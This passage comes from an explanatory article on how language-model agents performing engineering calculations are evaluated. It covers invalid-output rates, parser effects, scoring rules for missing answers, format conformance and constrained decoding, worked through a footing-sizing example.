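# Invalid outputs, format consistency and accuracy in engineering calculations by language-model agents

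## What an engineering calculation asks of a language-model agent

An engineering calculation starts from known quantities, such as the loads on a column, and produces a number that someone uses in a design, such as the width of a foundation, the force in a beam, or the heat that reaches the skin of an aircraft. Since about 2024, researchers have been giving such calculations to language-model agents, which are programs built on the same technology as chatbots. An agent may produce no usable answer, an answer in a form that the next program cannot read, a wrong number, or a right number by a method that happens to work only once. Researchers measure these failures as invalid outputs, format consistency, numerical accuracy and methodological validity, respectively.

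### Models, agents and tools

A language model is a program that generates text, including code. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing. It builds each reply a few characters at a time, drawing each piece from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far, so the same question can produce different replies. Researchers therefore often give the model each problem several times, and each attempt is called a run. Replies also have a maximum length, so a long derivation can stop before it reaches its answer.

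On its own, a language model can only return text. *Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations* (Han, Uzuoka and Ueda, 2026) describes how geotechnical engineers, who work with soil and foundations, got past this limit. In an early test from 2024, the engineer described a problem to a chatbot, ran the code it returned by hand, and went back to the conversation to fix whatever had failed. In the same period, another researcher gave a language model a set of calculation tools, including a function for bearing capacity, the pressure at which the soil under a foundation gives way. The model solved a foundation problem by choosing which tool to call and reading the results.

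That combination of model and tools is an agent, which Han and colleagues define as a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model receives a goal and a list of tools, and its output names one of them. The program runs that tool and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the agent has met the goal. Each tool has a name, a description and a list of parameters. To make a tool call, the model writes the tool's name and fills in the parameters. For a foundation, it might call the bearing-capacity function with a width of 3 m and a depth of 1 m. Ordinary software then does the arithmetic, and the number it returns is added to the text the model continues from. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points out that a test of an agent therefore tests the model and the surrounding program together.

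Some agents do the arithmetic in the model's own text. *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists eighteen earlier engineering systems, only one of which calculates design quantities without running code. *Investigating the Potential of Large Language Model-Based Router Multi-Agent Architectures* (Youwai, Phim and colleagues, 2025) tested that system, which designs foundations, on models from that year. Its agents could search the web, but the language model itself wrote every number.

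Much of the work from 2026 concerns frames, the beams and columns that hold up buildings. *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a team of agents that works out a frame's joint positions, connecting members and loads from a user's description, then writes the input for three analysis programs. *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (2026) covers three-dimensional frames. *StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer process, from a client's request through the structural model and the solver to a written report, with models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

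Han and colleagues had agents calibrate a grain-by-grain simulation of sand against laboratory measurements. They tested seven language models in three sessions each, and twenty of the twenty-one sessions reached the targets. Other papers cover structural health monitoring, which uses measurements to judge the condition of a bridge or building (*SHM-Agents*, 2026), and the preparation of simulations of heat shields on hypersonic vehicles (*AeroTherm-GPT*, 2026).

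### From the agent's text to a number in use

Suppose an agent sizes a foundation and ends its reply with "The required width is B = 3.79 m". A person can use that sentence directly, but a program needs a parser, which is software that extracts the answer from the surrounding text. The parser might search for the letter B, an equals sign, a number and a unit, and pass on 3.79 and m. *TPS-CalcBench* (Zheng, Qiao and Huang, 2026), a test of heat and airflow calculations for hypersonic vehicles, uses search patterns of this kind and, when they fail, uses a small language model to extract the number.

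Parsing is easier when the sender and receiver agree on a format beforehand. Youwai and colleagues' agents receive and return JSON, a plain-text notation that puts every value in a named field. A schema specifies those fields. For the foundation, it could require a "width" field containing a number and a "unit" field containing "m".

After parsing, the number goes into a report for an engineer or into another program, which might use the width to calculate the required concrete thickness and amount of steel. Jeon and colleagues, for example, describe a system that estimates the probability that a structural component will fail. One agent writes the code for the estimate. A conventional program with no language model runs the code, parses the failure probability from the output, and places it in a record with fixed fields. Another agent uses the record to write the engineering interpretation.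 If the code crashes, the record contains an error message instead of the probability, and the last agent reports the error.

The parser in that system reads a solver's output rather than a model's prose, but its position in the chain is the same. Every later step depends on what it passes on, which is only a small part of what the earlier steps produced. Qin and colleagues warn that a plausible answer or a valid script can hide missing or inconsistent earlier steps.

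Researchers measure how often an agent is right by using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems with reference answers that its makers accept as correct and a rule for scoring replies against them. Zheng and colleagues required each problem to include enough data to solve it, to have one definite numerical answer confirmed by an expert, and to have scoring that reliably tells correct replies from incorrect ones. Their software extracted 4,560 candidates from a graduate textbook, many of which were duplicates or not actual problems, and they kept 420. Anthropic's guide gives a rougher test, which is whether two experts would independently reach the same verdict on a reply. According to the guide, scoring programs that match text patterns can also reject a valid answer because its wording is unexpected.

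An agent's results can be measured in four ways. A result is usable if it contains the requested quantity and the parser or reader can extract it; otherwise, it is an invalid output. Format consistency is how regularly outputs keep to the same agreed structure, fields and units across runs and problems. Numerical accuracy is how close the stated value is to the reference answer, judged by a stated tolerance. Methodological validity is whether the formulas, assumptions and steps suit the problem, regardless of the final number.

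### A footing worked in full

One of the example questions that Youwai and colleagues give asks for the dimensions, B by L, of a footing, the concrete pad that spreads a column's load over the soil. The column carries a dead load of 800 kN, the weight of the structure itself, and a live load of 800 kN from people, furniture and other things that come and go. Wind adds a moment of 800 kN·m, a turning effect that tends to tip the footing over. The allowable soil pressure is 200 kPa (200 kN per square metre), and the question also gives a safety factor of 2.5.

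In that form, the problem has no single answer. A footing 3 m wide and 4.46 m long would work if its long side runs in the direction the wind tips it, and so would many other rectangles. It is also unclear whether the 200 kPa already includes the safety factor of 2.5. An engineer who assumed it didn't would divide by 2.5 and get a square footing 5.55 m wide. We therefore assume that the footing is square and that the 200 kPa includes the safety factor, and we ignore the weight of the footing and of the soil on top of it.

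The vertical load is V = 800 + 800 = 1,600 kN. A load together with a moment has the same effect on the soil as the load alone, moved sideways from the centre of the footing by a distance called the eccentricity:

e = M/V = 800/1,600 = 0.5 m

The soil on that side carries more than the soil on the other. SkyCiv's *Eccentric Footings*, a help page from a maker of structural software, gives the usual formula, which assumes that pressure varies linearly from one edge to the other. For a square footing, the highest pressure is (V/B²)(1 + 6e/B). The formula holds only when e is at most B/6. Beyond that limit, the soil would have to pull down on the lightly loaded edge to keep the footing balanced. Soil cannot do this, so part of the footing lifts off.

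The smallest footing that will do is the one whose highest pressure is exactly the allowable one:

(1,600/B²)(1 + 3/B) = 200

Multiplying both sides by B³ and dividing by 200 gives

B³ = 8B + 24

The equation has no neat solution, but trial and error quickly gives an answer. At B = 3.7 the left side is 50.7 and the right side is 53.6, so the footing is too small. At B = 3.8 the sides are 54.9 and 54.4, so the footing is slightly too large. The two sides are equal at about B = 3.79 m. The formula still has to be checked, and it applies because the eccentricity of 0.5 m is less than B/6 (0.63 m). The pressure falls from 200 kPa at one edge to about 23 kPa at the other.

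That answer depends on the straight-line assumption, which not every authority uses to size footings. Caltrans' *Shallow Foundations* (2025), design guidance from California's transportation department, uses the straight-line formula for footings on rock and for the structural design of the concrete. To size a footing on soil, it assumes a uniform pressure over a reduced area, with the width cut by twice the eccentricity. The equation then becomes B(B − 1) = 8, which gives a width of about 3.37 m. Both widths are defensible, so a benchmark that used this problem would have to specify the method. The reference answer is 3.79 m with the straight-line method.

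### Five replies to the footing problem

Now suppose that five runs bring back five different replies, and that the schema asks for a width in metres with its unit.

1. "B = 3.79 m", from the derivation above. This reply passes on all four measures.

2. "B = 2.83 m". The agent has divided 1,600 kN by 200 kPa, got an area of 8 m² and taken the square root, with no allowance for the wind. The reply is usable and in the right form, but it fails on numerical accuracy, and on methodological validity too, because the method leaves out one of the loads. The eccentricity now exceeds B/6, so part of the footing would lift off the soil. By SkyCiv's formula for that case the pressure at the loaded edge would be a little over 410 kPa, about twice what the soil is allowed to carry.

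3. "B = 3.79 m", from a wrong formula. The agent might have taken the same 8 m² and added a flat 80 percent "for the moment", which makes 14.4 m², and the square root of that is 3.79. The agreement is an accident of these particular loads. The reply fails only on methodological validity, and its last line is identical to that of the correct one.

4. "3790", with no unit, at the end of a correct derivation. An engineer would guess that this means millimetres, and in millimetres the number is right. It fails on format, since the schema asked for metres and a unit. A program that expects metres would read it as a footing nearly four kilometres wide.

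5. A derivation that sets up B³ = 8B + 24 correctly and breaks off there, because the reply has reached its maximum length. The method is sound as far as it goes, but there is no width for a parser to extract or for anyone to compare with 3.79 m, so this is an invalid output.

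## Invalid outputs and how to count them

An output is invalid when nobody can use or score it as an answer. It may be empty, stop partway, leave out the requested quantity, or contain an answer the parser cannot find. The invalid-output rate is the share of attempted runs that produce an invalid output. Wrong answers do not count towards it, so the reply "B = 2.83 m" to the footing problem is valid.

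*CausalEvo* (Zhang, 2026) gives a version of this definition that a program can apply. The study covers an agent that does medical calculations, such as estimating how well a patient's kidneys work from age, weight and a blood test. Like engineering calculations, these calculations have a formula, units and a numerical answer. Zhang counts an output as valid if the request to the model succeeded, the reply ended normally, and the parser accepted one number as the answer.

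### Four causes

An output can fail that test because of the service that runs the model, the limit on reply length, the model itself, or the parser.

Researchers usually send problems over the internet to a company that runs the model, and a request can fail before the model writes anything. Such failures do not show whether a model can estimate a heat flux. Because of them, Zheng and colleagues left three models, including GPT-5, out of the ranking in their test of heat and airflow calculations.

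The length limit applies to tokens, which are pieces of text a few characters long. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they reply, and the reasoning usually counts toward the same limit, so a model can reach the limit before it gives an answer. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave fifteen models lists of 2,000 short items and asked which of two labels applied to more of them. The limit was 20,000 tokens, and each model had up to three attempts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave no usable answer in 89 percent of trials and MiniMax M2.7 in 95 percent, often because they had used up their tokens. Qwen3.6-Plus, which has separate limits for reasoning and for the answer, always answered. A related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, failed in 34 percent of trials, and that rate fell substantially when the researchers raised its limit to 100,000 tokens.

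Other failures come from the model. It may refuse, discuss the problem without giving the quantity, or give two contradictory values. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) asked models to imitate survey respondents and return a probability for each possible answer in JSON. On one of the two surveys, 85 percent of the outputs from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, were invalid. The parser gave refusals and unreadable replies the same flag, so the figure does not show whether the model declined to answer or got the notation wrong.

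Finally, the parser may miss a good answer. For example, a parser that searches for "B =" will not extract the width from "The footing should be 3.79 m wide", although an engineer would accept that answer.

### Hard cases

Some replies fit the definition awkwardly, and a benchmark needs a rule for them before the runs begin.

One kind of invalid output is a request for missing data. Given the original footing problem, an agent might ask whether the footing is square and whether the allowable pressure includes the safety factor, as a careful engineer would. The run counts as invalid because the agent gave no width, but the fault is in the problem statement, and the benchmark's makers should complete it and run it again. If they want to test whether agents notice gaps, they can make the request the reference answer, so that the same reply counts as valid and correct. If an agent asks for a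 number already in the question, the agent is at fault. A parser cannot tell the two kinds of request apart, so a person has to read them.

Unexpected notation causes a different problem. If a reply ends with "3,79 m", using the decimal comma common in much of Europe, a parser that doesn't recognise the number will record an invalid output, while one that strips commas as thousands separators will read 379 m and record a wrong answer. The agent's work is the same in both cases, and the remedy is to correct the parser and rescore the saved replies.

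*EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of engineering problems, describes a real case of this kind. One problem asked for a signal at whole-number times n, and the reference answer was cos(15πn/8). A model answered cos(πn/8). The two are equal at every whole n, because 15π/8 is 2π minus π/8, and both experts who read the reply called it correct. The scoring program compared the numbers in the two expressions and gave half credit.

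An agent may also never reach a decision. If it runs one analysis after another until it hits a limit on steps, the output is plainly invalid. A reply of "3.37 m or 3.79 m, depending on the method" is less obviously invalid, since both widths are defensible in practice. But the next program needs a single width, so the reply is invalid under the definition used here. Scoring programs can miss this. In EngTrace, the program gave half credit to an answer with two values for one quantity, which expert readers called wrong. A definite but unhelpful answer still counts as valid. In the label-counting test, Chen and colleagues counted a reply of "tie" as a valid answer, though a wrong one because one label always had a majority.

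### How much of the rate comes from the parser

The invalid-output rate depends on the parser as well as the model, and the parser's share can be large. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured this share in *BERT-as-a-Judge* for 36 openly available models on 15 sets of questions. They told each model to end its reply with "Final answer:" followed by the answer, and a parser searched for that pattern. Another language model separately judged whether each reply was correct, and it agreed with human labellers on 97.5 percent of a sample. The gap between the parser-based score and the judge's score shows how much accuracy was lost to parsing.

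On mathematics problems with free-form answers, the parser failed on more than 60 percent of the replies from Llama-3 70B, a model from 2024. The model's measured accuracy was 30 points too low, and parser failures accounted for 29 of those points, so nearly half of the replies that the parser couldn't read contained a correct answer. The parser also failed on about 20 percent of the replies from Qwen-3 32B, but this lowered its measured accuracy by only 2.6 points. Most of those replies were therefore wrong or unfinished, and the limit of 2,048 tokens may have cut some of them off. Both models are old as of late 2026, and newer ones may follow the requested wording more reliably.

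Scoring can be wrong even when few outputs are invalid. When Gemma-3 27B answered questions about a passage of text, the parser could read almost every reply, yet the measured accuracy was 29 points too low. The model tended to give longer answers than the reference, and the program that compared the two marked these correct answers as wrong, so a check for invalid outputs would miss them.

Gull and colleagues use a much looser parser. It looks for a "Final Answer" heading, then for the label "Answer:", then for the last mention of the word "answer", and otherwise takes the last 700 characters of the reply. If it finds no heading or label, it still treats the reply as readable if those last 700 characters contain a number or an expected word such as "turbulent". This parser seldom rejects a good answer over its layout, but it can treat unfinished work as an answer. The footing derivation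 that broke off at B³ = 8B + 24 gives no width, but this parser would find the 8 and the 24 and pass the reply on as a wrong answer. The strict parser in the previous test would classify the same reply as invalid.

An invalid-output rate is hard to interpret without the parser's rules. It also helps to keep every reply in full, with a record of why it ended. In Zhang's study, one of the final agent's 120 results was invalid, but the summary records do not include the cause.

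### The accounting

Let N be the number of runs attempted, V the number with a valid output, and C the number with a correct one. Each run then has exactly one of three outcomes: correct (C runs), valid but wrong (V − C), or invalid (N − V). Zhang sets out these counts and three rates:

- validity = V/N
- valid-only accuracy = C/V
- overall accuracy = C/N

The invalid-output rate is 1 − V/N. The V cancels when the first two rates are multiplied together, so

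C/N = (V/N) × (C/V)

Overall accuracy can therefore be low because the agent often fails to answer, because its answers are often wrong, or both. Almost all the failures of Zhang's agent, which ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, were wrong answers. It gave 72 correct answers, 47 valid but wrong ones and 1 invalid output. Its validity was 119/120, or 99.2 percent, and its valid-only accuracy was 72/119, or 60.5 percent. Multiplying the two gives its overall accuracy, 60.0 percent.

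In the label-counting test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar valid-only accuracy, at 79 and 82 percent. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave valid answers in only 11 percent of trials, so its overall accuracy was roughly 9 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave valid answers in 99 percent, for an overall accuracy of about 81 percent. Chen and colleagues report the invalid-output rate next to the accuracy, and they dropped DeepSeek-V4-Pro from their later experiments because so few of its trials were valid.

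### Two rules for a missing answer

Engineering benchmarks differ in how they count a run with no readable answer. The two main choices are to score it 0 or to leave it out of the average.

EngTrace uses the first rule. It has 150 templates, 30 each for chemical, electrical, civil, industrial and mechanical engineering. Each template is a short program that writes problems. For example, one template describes a mass attached to two springs. Each time it runs, it picks a mass between 5 and 100 kg and a stiffness for each spring, decides whether the springs are in series or in parallel, and calculates the reference answer and the steps that lead to it. Domain experts wrote the templates from textbooks and handbooks, and three experts in the relevant branch had to approve each one. Gull and colleagues also mixed in 20 templates with deliberate errors, and the reviewers rejected all of them.

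Each template produced 15 problems, for a total of 2,250. Eleven models, most of them from 2026, attempted every problem once without tools, so the results describe the models alone, not agents built on them. Of the 24,750 replies, 263 (1.1 percent) had no readable answer. These scored 0, the same as a wrong answer, because Gull and colleagues regard giving an answer within the length limit as part of the task. The researchers retried failed requests to the service, so those failures do not affect the figure.

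Zheng and colleagues use both rules in one benchmark. Their table of numerical results covers all 420 problems and counts a missing answer as wrong. Their main score, which rates the written solution out of 100, covers only the problems for which the model gave a usable answer and a second model managed to grade it. If the software cannot extract an answer, a person tries, and if that also fails, the problem is excluded from the main score. They report the share of problems answered beside each score and leave any model below 80 percent out of the ranking. They say they tested 13 models but rank 12 and name six others as excluded, so the total is unclear.

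Scoring a missing answer as 0 encourages an unsure agent to guess, because a wrong number also scores 0. An engineer might well prefer a blank to a wrong number.

Excluding missing answers from the average rewards skipping hard problems. A model that would score 90 on the easier 336 of the 420 problems and 30 on the other 84 averages 78 if it answers everything. If it skips the 84 hard problems, it averages 90 and stays in the ranking, because answering 80 percent is enough. The threshold limits how much a model can gain this way, but a model just above it is not penalized for missing answers.

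The choice affects the published ranking, which covers models from 2025 and early 2026. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 87.6 percent of the problems and came fourth with a score of 79.2. If each missing answer scored 0, it would have about 69 points and come eighth. GPT-5.1 came second with 82.2 and would fall to about 78.6, just behind GLM-5, which answered every problem and scored 79.8. Both estimates assume that the answers the grading model failed to grade were as good as the others. Zheng and colleagues put the uncertainty in their scores at 3 to 5 points, so GPT-5.1's fall behind GLM-5 could be noise, but DeepSeek-V3.1 would lose about 10 points, twice the upper end of that range.

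Benchmarks in other fields also leave out missing answers. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) compare models' judgements of blame with people's in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*. They exclude invalid predictions when calculating accuracy. They also compare how models and people rank those involved, and they leave a whole scenario out of this comparison if it has one invalid prediction. A similar rule for a structural frame would discard all the calculated member forces if one were missing.

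### From seventh place to first

The EngTrace results show how much the rule for counting invalid outputs can matter even when such outputs are rare. The table lists the seven highest-scoring models. Its last column is the score divided by the share of readable replies, so it is approximate.

| Model | Score with unreadable replies as 0 | Unreadable replies | Score on readable replies only |
|---|---|---|---|
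| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.988 | 0.4% | 0.992 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.987 | 0.1% | 0.988 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.980 | 0.7% | 0.987 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.972 | 2.0% | 0.992 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.969 | 0.0% | 0.969 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.969 | 1.4% | 0.983 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.950 | 4.4% | 0.994 |

GLM-5.3 returned nothing on 99 of the 2,250 problems because it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Its overall score is 0.950, which ranks seventh. Counting only the readable replies, which make up 0.956 of the total, raises its score to about 0.994, and Gull and colleagues report that this moves it to first. Overall, it lost about 112 of the 2,250 points, 99 of them because of empty replies.

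The top five models lost points in the same way, 231 in total over 11,250 replies. They lost 71 on replies with no readable answer, 34 on partly correct answers that earned half credit, and 126 on wrong answers. Replies with no readable answer were less than 1 percent of all replies but accounted for almost a third of the lost points. When models get nearly everything else right, a small invalid-output rate can determine their ranking.

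The right score for GLM-5.3 depends on what the reader wants to know. An engineer who uses the model with that length limit will get a correct answer to about 95 percent of problems like these. The 0.994 score covers only the problems the model finished, which were not a representative sample.

### Why the missing answers are not a random sample

Invalid outputs rarely fall on problems at random, so valid-only accuracy can be a poor estimate of how a model does on all the problems. A hard problem needs a longer derivation, so the output is more likely to hit the length limit. It also has more steps at which an agent can get stuck or give up.

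The EngTrace results for GLM-5.3 show this. The experts rated each template Easy, Intermediate or Advanced, and the model scored 0.984 on Easy problems and 0.865 on Advanced ones. The difference disappears when only readable replies are counted, so the lower score on Advanced problems came from empty replies. The model lost about 69 points on the 510 Advanced problems, but wrong or partly correct answers account for only about 13 lost points on the whole benchmark. The published scores therefore imply that at least 54 of the 99 empty replies were to Advanced problems, which make up less than a quarter of the benchmark.

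This clustering can also make a service look unreliable. Eight companies ran GLM-5.3 for the test, and 73 percent of the replies from one of them were unreadable. That company handled only 15 replies, from five templates, and its score was within 0.02 of the model's average on those templates. It probably happened to receive problems on which the model often reached its output limit, although 15 replies are too few to be sure.

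Missing answers can also distort a comparison between two versions of an agent. Gull and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b, the lowest-scoring of the eleven models, the governing equations for 405 problems, and its score rose by 0.068. Part of the gain came from fewer empty replies. On the 388 problems that the model answered both with and without the equations, the gain was 0.044. The smaller figure is the better estimate of how much the equations improved the model's answers, because the larger one also includes the benefit of finishing more often.

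Without knowing what the missing answers would have been, we can still put limits on the accuracy. The lowest possible value treats every invalid output as wrong, and the highest treats every one as right:

C/N ≤ accuracy ≤ (C + N − V)/N

The distance between the two limits is the invalid-output rate, and valid-only accuracy lies between them. The limits are 0.950 and 0.994 for GLM-5.3. Those for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 0.988 and 0.992, fall inside that range, so the results do not show which model would do better with no output limit. Finding out requires rerunning the unfinished problems with a higher output limit. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the label-counting test, the limits are about 9 and 98 percent, so its valid-only accuracy of 79 percent is nearly meaningless as an estimate for the whole test.

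### What zero invalid outputs can prove

An agent that produces no invalid outputs in a test may still produce some in use. Suppose it completes 81 runs without one. If its true invalid-output rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)⁸¹. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/81) ≈ 0.036

A true rate of 3.6 percent would still produce no invalid outputs one time in twenty, so the test rules out only higher rates at 95 percent confidence. A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of runs, which gives 3.7 percent here. Some researchers use a two-sided interval, which puts the upper limit at 4.5 percent.

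The calculation assumes that each run gives new information, but repeated runs of one problem often have the same outcome. If the 81 runs were three attempts at each of 27 problems, and all three attempts always ended alike, there would be only 27 independent results and the upper limit would be 10.5 percent. Most tests fall between this case and full independence. Gull and colleagues allow for this in their statistics by treating the template, rather than the individual problem, as the unit, because the 15 problems from one template share a procedure.

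Zhang found 959 valid outputs out of 960 across eight versions of the agent's instructions. If those were 960 independent runs, the true invalid-output rate would be below about 0.5 percent. But all eight versions worked on the same 120 cases, so the runs can't be treated as independent. The final version alone had one invalid output in 120, which puts the upper limit on its rate at about 3.9 percent. To show that an agent's rate is below 1 percent, a researcher would need 299 independent runs with no invalid outputs.

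## Format consistency

Format consistency covers differences between valid outputs in layout, field names, units and sign conventions. One run might end with "B = 3.79 m" and the next with "width: 3790 mm". An engineer can use either, and a flexible parser can extract a number from both, so neither adds to the invalid-output rate. But a program written for one form may misread the other. Sign conventions are easy to overlook, but a force of −500 kN means compression in some structural programs and tension in others.

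### Five levels of conformance

Suppose an agent must return the footing's size in metres, as a JSON record, to a program that checks the soil pressure. The program's developers defined `b` as half the width, as some textbook formulas do, so the correct record for a width of 3.79 m is `{"b": 1.895, "unit": "m"}`.

The table lists five requirements in order. Each example meets the requirements above it and fails at its own level.

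| Level | Requirement | Record that fails here |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | The text is readable as JSON | `{"b": 1.895, "unit": "m"` |
| Fields | Both "b" and "unit" are present | `{"width": 1.895, "unit": "m"}` |
| Types | "b" holds a number and "unit" holds text | `{"b": "1.895 m", "unit": "m"}` |
| Units | The unit is metres | `{"b": 1895, "unit": "mm"}` |
| Meaning | "b" is half the width | `{"b": 3.79, "unit": "m"}` |

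The last record passes every check of syntax, fields, types and units, and its total width of 3.79 m is correct. But the next program doubles that width to 7.58 m and calculates a maximum soil pressure of about 39 kPa, when the real footing puts 200 kPa on the soil.

That misreading makes a sound design look oversized, but it can also make the program accept a bad one. The 2.83 m footing, which was sized without the wind load, puts about twice the allowable pressure on the soil. If the agent writes 2.83 in the field, the program treats the footing as 5.66 m wide, calculates a pressure of about 76 kPa and accepts the design. A clearer field name, such as "half_width_m", would make the mistake less likely.

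### Measuring conformance

The most direct measure is the pass rate at each level, the share of all runs whose records meet that requirement and every one above it. A program can check syntax, fields, types and units. Checking the meaning requires a test problem with a known answer, because the record alone doesn't show which width the value refers to. For the footing, a tester could pass the record to the next program and see whether it calculates an area of 14.4 m² or 57.5 m².

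These pass rates need to be kept separate from accuracy, because an answer can be right but in the wrong format. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked models for answers in specified formats and scored the answers for correctness even when the format was wrong. OLMo 3.1 32B, an openly available model, followed the format in 64.6 percent of its outputs but answered correctly in 71.8 percent, so at least 7 percent of its outputs had a right answer in the wrong format.

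Another measure is the share of problems whose repeated runs all conform. Suppose an agent attempts ten problems three times each, and 27 of the 30 records conform, for a pass rate of 90 percent. The share of problems that conform on every run is also 90 percent if the three failures are all on one problem, but it falls to 70 percent if they are on three different problems.

It also helps to record how much manual correction the outputs need, measured by the number of changes or the time spent making them. An agent that always answers in millimetres instead of the required unit fails every unit check, but one line of code can correct all its records. An agent that switches to millimetres in one record out of ten has a much better pass rate but may cause more work, because someone has to find the records that need converting.

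Some graders instead mark each answer on how clear and well organized it looks. That is reasonable for a report that people will read, but it does not show whether a program can use the result. A neat table with "3790" under the heading "Width" might score well even though it doesn't state the unit, and a program might be able to use a bare record that scores badly for having no explanation.

### How constrained decoding works

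A prompt can ask for a JSON record, but the model may still write a sentence before it or leave out a quotation mark. Constrained decoding prevents this by controlling which tokens the model can write:

1. Before the model starts, software converts the schema into a grammar, which is a set of rules for what can come next at each point in the record.
2. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary.
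3. The software sets the probability of every token that would break the grammar to zero.
4. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, then draws the next token from them.

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), converting a complex schema can take one to five seconds, but the software can reuse the result for every request with that schema.

Suppose the model has written `{"b":` and its next token could be "3" (probability 0.5), "1" (0.1), a quotation mark (0.3) or the word "about" (0.1). The schema requires a number, so the software bars the quotation mark and the word. The two digits have a total probability of Z = 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and dividing by Z gives their new probabilities:

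- "3": 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83
- "1": 0.1/0.6 ≈ 0.17

Constrained decoding ensures that the field contains a number, but the correct value is 1.895, and the model is still five times as likely to start with 3 as with 1. It has removed a 40 percent chance of a visible format error, and most of that probability has moved to the wrong answer.

### What a grammar cannot check

Constrained decoding guarantees that a finished record has the required form. A schema can also set the unit or limit a number to a range, which rules out some wrong answers but does not determine which permitted value is right.

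Allowing only one unit in the schema can hide an error. If the agent has worked in millimetres and the schema allows only "m", the result may be `{"b": 1895, "unit": "m"}`. Without the constraint, the agent might have written "mm", and a unit check would have caught the mismatch.

In a test of calendar requests in *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026), a user asked for a 30-minute meeting with someone called Leo. Under constrained decoding, the model produced a record with the right date, time, person and topic, but with a duration of 180 minutes. The schema required the duration to be a whole number of at least 1, so the record passed, and a calendar program would have booked three hours.

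A required field can also lead a model to supply a value it should have left out. Kanagawa (2026), in *Deterministic Compliance Failures in Large Language Models*, gave six models a fixed procedure for adjusting an industrial controller. In one of the four test cases, Microsoft's Copilot in its "Smart" mode found the correct adjustment but then, when it should have stopped, added a second adjustment of zero because, in its words, the format "always asks for" one. This is a single reply in a small test, but a simple remedy is for the schema to allow "not calculated" in the field, so that a zero always means a calculated zero.

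Examples in a prompt can cause similar problems. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Fu and Wu (2026) asked models to list the links between the steps needed to answer a question. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, returned disconnected networks in 47.2 percent of cases, which the researchers attribute to the model copying the example in the schema. With a different schema, its score for correct links rose from 0.81 to about 0.92. An agent that lists which joints each beam connects could make the same kind of mistake in output that has every required field.

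Constrained decoding also doesn't guarantee a valid record when the output limit cuts the reply short, because it ensures only that the text so far could be the beginning of one. If the footing record stops at `{"b": 1.8`, a strict parser rejects it. A lenient parser might add the missing brace and read a half-width of 1.8 m, which gives a footing 3.6 m wide and a soil pressure of about 226 kPa, above the allowable 200 kPa. The software that runs the model usually reports whether a reply ended normally or hit the limit, so the receiving program can reject unfinished records before trying to repair them.

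Format enforcement does not always produce perfect conformance, and cut-off replies may be one reason. In Lee and colleagues' tests of six open models, enforcement raised the share of outputs in the correct format from 55.7 to 92.2 percent.

### Whether strict formats lower accuracy

Researchers disagree about whether making a model follow a format makes its answers worse. In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam, Wu and colleagues compared free-form answers with answers in formats such as JSON and XML, and reported a significant decline in reasoning under the format restrictions. But the effect depended on the task. On one medical diagnosis test, Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better in JSON, perhaps because the format limited it to the possible answers.

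Will Kurt of .txt, a company that develops software for structured outputs, disputed the evaluation in a reply, *Say What You Mean*. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), a blog post that examined both sides, agreed that the results for Llama-3-8B came mostly from poor prompts, unfair comparisons and misuse of a second model as the parser, but still concluded that structured outputs can lower performance. All these tests used models from 2024 or earlier.

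#### Asking for a format and enforcing it

A format can affect accuracy in two ways. The request in the prompt changes how the model writes, and constrained decoding then prevents it from choosing some tokens. Lee and colleagues measured the two effects separately on models released in 2024 and 2025. They gave the models questions in mathematics, science and logic with no format, with a requested format, and with the same request plus constrained decoding. Average accuracy for the six open models was 61.5, 57.3 and 55.7 percent, respectively, so most of the loss came from the request.

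Their results also show that parsing can exaggerate the loss. On the mathematics problems, the average loss was 10.1 points when the original program scored the answers, but 6.6 points when they were scored by a language model that could recognize correct answers in any layout. About a third of the apparent loss therefore came from the scoring.

Three of the four commercial models in the study lost little or nothing when asked for a format, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points on average. But one of the three, GPT-5.4 nano, did badly when the researchers enforced formats other than JSON. On the mathematics problems, enforcing XML lowered its score by 59 points. It often filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problem. The researchers suggest that its developers had trained it for JSON and that this training did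 not carry over to other formats.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a larger effect from enforcement. Enforcement lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 points for gpt-oss-20b (with a lot of noise) and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, while only asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. The two studies' results are fairly similar for Qwen3-8B, the model they share, since Lee and colleagues' averages imply a drop of about 2 points from enforcement. The large effect comes from Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model that Lee and colleagues did not test.

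#### Why enforcement might help

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that enforcement should not lower accuracy at all if the prompt and the expected format stay the same. Suppose the model has finished its reasoning and the right answer satisfies the grammar. Constrained decoding divides the probability of each allowed token by Z, the total probability of the tokens allowed at that point. Over an answer of T tokens, this gives

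P(right answer, constrained) = P(right answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

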